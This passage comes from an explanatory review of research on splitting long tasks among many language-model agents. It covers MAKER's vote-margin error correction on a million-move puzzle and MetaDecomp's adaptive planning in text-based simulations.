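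Suppose an agent gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If the winning answer needs a lead of v votes, the chance of completing N moves without an error is:

P(no errors) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵛ]^(−N)

If agents get one move in a thousand wrong, a single vote per move has practically no chance of getting through 1,048,575 moves without an error. Requiring the chosen move to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. If each agent did many moves, voting would need many more votes, because long lists of moves seldom match exactly.

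This worked because the puzzle is unusually easy to divide:

- The prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the agents only had to carry it out.
- A short list of disk positions tells the next agent everything it needs. Anchan and Sen calculate that over a million steps, a hand-off can't lose more than about one part in a million.
- Every move is small and similar to the others, and the error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks increased.
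- Each move has one right answer under the strategy, so software can count votes by looking for exact matches.
- Different agents seldom made the same mistake. In two trials of 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times.

The last condition matters because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the agents make. To reduce shared mistakes, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were often signs of confusion. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

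An agent working alone, without checking its moves, would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million to have an even chance of finishing the puzzle. So a stronger model would not necessarily remove the need for division and voting here. But Meyerson and colleagues did not let their agents use tools, and they acknowledge that a computer program can solve the puzzle. A capable agent allowed to write one would not need a million hand-offs. They say we still don't know whether some important problems are impossible to divide this finely.

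### Who chooses the steps?

People fixed the steps in advance for MAKER, and Gowda did the same in the scene editor. In LAGO and in Srivastava and colleagues' system, a model decided how to divide each task. This difference may explain why the evidence about stronger models conflicts. A fixed rule doesn't improve with the model, so eventually the model can do better without it. When the model divides the task itself, a stronger model may also divide it better. The studies did not test this explanation by giving the same models both kinds of division.

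Like TaReD's agent, an agent that chooses its own steps can also revise them as it works. In *MetaDecomp* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), agents did household tasks and science experiments in text-based simulations. The system adapts an initial plan using procedures from earlier tasks, then revises it if progress stalls. For example, an agent that already holds a clean mug can go straight to putting it away.

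In single runs, stopping the system from adapting the initial plan lowered success on the household tasks from 89% to 79%, and the average score on the science experiments from 72 to 57 out of 100. The agent could still revise its plan during the task, so later changes did not fully compensate for a poor start. The whole system's advantage over an agent working one action at a time did not shrink steadily as the models grew. In the main experiments on science tasks, it was 8.8 points with a model of 8 billion weights, 13.0 with 9 billion and 8.5 with 27 billion.

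Reusing an old division into subtasks can be worse than having none. Wang and colleagues gave agents procedures from the household tasks to use on 480 tasks of other kinds. Where the procedures covered most of what a task needed, success rose by 12 percentage points. Where they covered only part of it, success fell by three points (eight of 265 tasks), which could be due to chance. The drop was clearer within the household tasks. When agents used procedures for only moving an object on tasks that also required cooling it, success fell from 71% to 51%.
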